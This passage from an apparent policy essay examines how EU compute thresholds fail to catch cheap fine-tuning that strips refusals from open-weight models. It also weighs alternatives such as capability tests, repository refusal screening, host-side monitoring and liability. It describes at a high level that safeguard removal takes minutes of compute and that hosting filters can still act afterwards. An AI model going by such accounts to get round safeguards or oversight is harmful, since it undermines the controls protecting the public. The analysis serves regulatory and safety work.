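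None of these remedies would work for changes in a model's behaviour. To cover the tuning run on 6,000 examples, a threshold would have to be as low as about 20 minutes of compute on a single H100. It would then apply to a hospital that adds refusals as well as to someone who removes them, because the amount of compute doesn't depend on whether the change makes the model better or worse. Gomes (2026) makes a similar point about the Commission's guidelines in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that the most dangerous modifications take too little compute to reach any threshold for a significant change.

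Still, a change in behaviour is much more serious in a capable model. If someone removes the refusals from a model that knows little about biology, it may write offensive text but can't help much with a biological weapon. A threshold that reliably identified the most capable models would therefore show where a loss of safeguards could do the most harm, even though it couldn't detect that loss.

### Four loopholes

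Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to get more capability from less training compute. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which close some of the gaps. The table compares their estimates with the European rules.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Counts in full for the original developer, but makes a modifier a provider only above one third |
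| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Generating private training data counts, but training the teacher does not |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20–76% less training compute | The compute behind the existing weights counts |
| Using more compute to answer each question | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more when answering | Doesn't count, unless the answers become private training data |

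Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. That is about half the Commission's limit, but for the 32-billion-parameter model it would still be 900,000 times the compute used to tune on 6,000 examples. Their proposal addresses gains in general capability and would do almost nothing about changes in behaviour.

Distillation remains the largest gap in the European rules. Suppose a teacher model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if the teacher writes a billion tokens for a student, this adds 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the student's total. The teacher's training compute doesn't count toward that total. A company that buys answers from a hosted model may not be able to estimate the compute used to generate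 them, since it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher uses.

The compute used to generate training data doesn't count either if the data is public, because the Commission thinks such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. This helps people who share safety datasets, but also anyone who reuses a published dataset of a frontier model's reasoning.

The gap left by the compute a model uses to answer questions is harder to close. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. A hosting company can at least limit how much compute each customer uses. The developer of an open-weight model can't know how much compute other people will use to run it, so no estimate made before release could include that compute.

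### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters can reply that thresholds are meant only to identify the upstream developers that regulators should examine more closely. Pistillo and Villalobos describe them as a simple but imprecise way to preselect potentially dangerous models, which then face tests and reporting duties. Ansari reviews the literature and similarly concludes that thresholds remain useful for screening models at the training stage but can't regulate what happens afterwards.

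This answers the complaint about capabilities well, provided someone also looks for capable models below the threshold. It answers the complaint about behaviour only if upstream developers have to consider what others will do to their models.

The Commission's guidelines seem to support this. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals, though the Commission doesn't say so directly. The provider of an open-weight model would then have to test it after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

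Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess that risk. If a 32-billion-parameter model took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, its developer has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model, and neither does anyone who fine-tunes it cheaply. The smallest models are even further below the compute threshold. A one-billion-parameter model would need more than 1,600 trillion training tokens to reach it.

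### What the alternatives would catch

The table compares five other ways to decide who has duties.

| Basis for duties | Would catch | Would miss | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Later changes in behaviour, unless someone tests each version | Developers and government testers |
| Company size | The richest developers | Small firms and individuals | A few large companies |
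| Removal of safeguards | Openly published "uncensored" models | Private changes | Modifiers, and whoever checks them |
| Hosting | Misuse of models on public services | Models on people's own machines | Hosting companies and repositories |
| Use | Harmful products in regulated fields | Secret or criminal use | Companies that sell or use the products |

Testing a model's capabilities directly is better than estimating them from training compute. The EU AI Act already allows such tests, since it defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and presumes those capabilities in models above a compute threshold. But testing takes skilled people, and the EU's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Using compute to choose which models to test first would make sense, as long as the unit can also test suspicious models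 below the threshold.

If an open-weight model can't do anything especially dangerous when tested with its safeguards removed, regulators have less reason to worry about each person who removes them. One such test of the original model could replace thousands of tests of modified versions, at least until better tools make the same weights more capable. It would reveal little about accidents, however, so a clinic would still need to check that its own version refuses to recommend a dangerous dose.

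For this reason, Hacker and Holweg propose in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and the company that adapts it test the result in its intended setting. If both keep a copy of the base model, they can run the same request on it when something goes wrong. A fault that appears only in the adapted version probably came from the adaptation.

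Duties based on company size are the easiest to enforce, because companies already report their revenue. They also spare small developers the expense of compliance. But because removing an open-weight model's refusals is so cheap, revenue is a poor guide to what someone can do with the model. The American state laws combine a revenue threshold with a compute threshold, which suits laws about frontier laboratories but leaves cheap modification to other rules.

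A duty triggered by removing safeguards would address cheap modification most directly. Hacker and Holweg suggest a similar approach that combines a compute threshold with a check on whether the change creates a new risk or increases an existing one. The risk check matters more here, because most harmful tuning would escape the test if it also had to meet the compute threshold.

It is hard to decide what counts as a safeguard. The community version of Qwen that Ko tested no longer refused questions about the Tiananmen crackdown, and few people outside China would want a law against that change. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, as it did in the *SafeGene* experiments. A rule that covered every drop in refusals would apply to many careful companies, and one that required intent would be hard to enforce. A narrower rule could cover only people who publish models that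 have lost most of their refusals on a fixed set of requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Checking this would take about one GPU-hour per model, but the check would not detect anyone who keeps the model private.

Gomes suggests using the hardware instead, with chips that keep a verifiable record of training runs and limits on how much computing people can do without such a record. These limits might help with large training runs but seem less promising for small ones. Tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens takes as much compute as generating 9 million tokens with it, so a limit low enough to stop the tuning would also stop a great deal of ordinary use.

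Hosting companies are in a better position to act because they can filter requests and answers whatever has happened to the weights, even if fine-tuning has defeated the controls inside the model. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running models and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial services. Controls on the host's platform depend on the host's cooperation, though, and Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring every request also reduces users' privacy.

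Repositories could screen the files they distribute. Gomes reports that Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models by 2025. Running a short refusal test on all of them, at one GPU-hour each, would take 2 million GPU-hours and cost about $6 million. Screening only the most downloaded language models would cost far less and would cover most of the people at risk from a careless release. Anyone determined to distribute an uncensored model could still post it elsewhere.

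Rules on use depend on what a product does, so the amount of compute used to modify the model inside it makes no difference. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose changes make an AI system high-risk may become that system's new provider under the Act. A clinic could therefore have duties even if its fine-tuning took a few minutes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the start date of these rules as December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

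Liability could give companies a reason to be careful sooner. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules and pay for harm from defects. They want product liability law and the AI Act to use the same test of substantial modification. If courts adopted the Commission's one-third rule as that test, almost no modifier would count as a manufacturer, so liability would depend mostly on the check for new or greater risks. Regulators would also need to keep some duties on the original developer, since weak rules that apply only to downstream firms can lead that developer to do less about safety.
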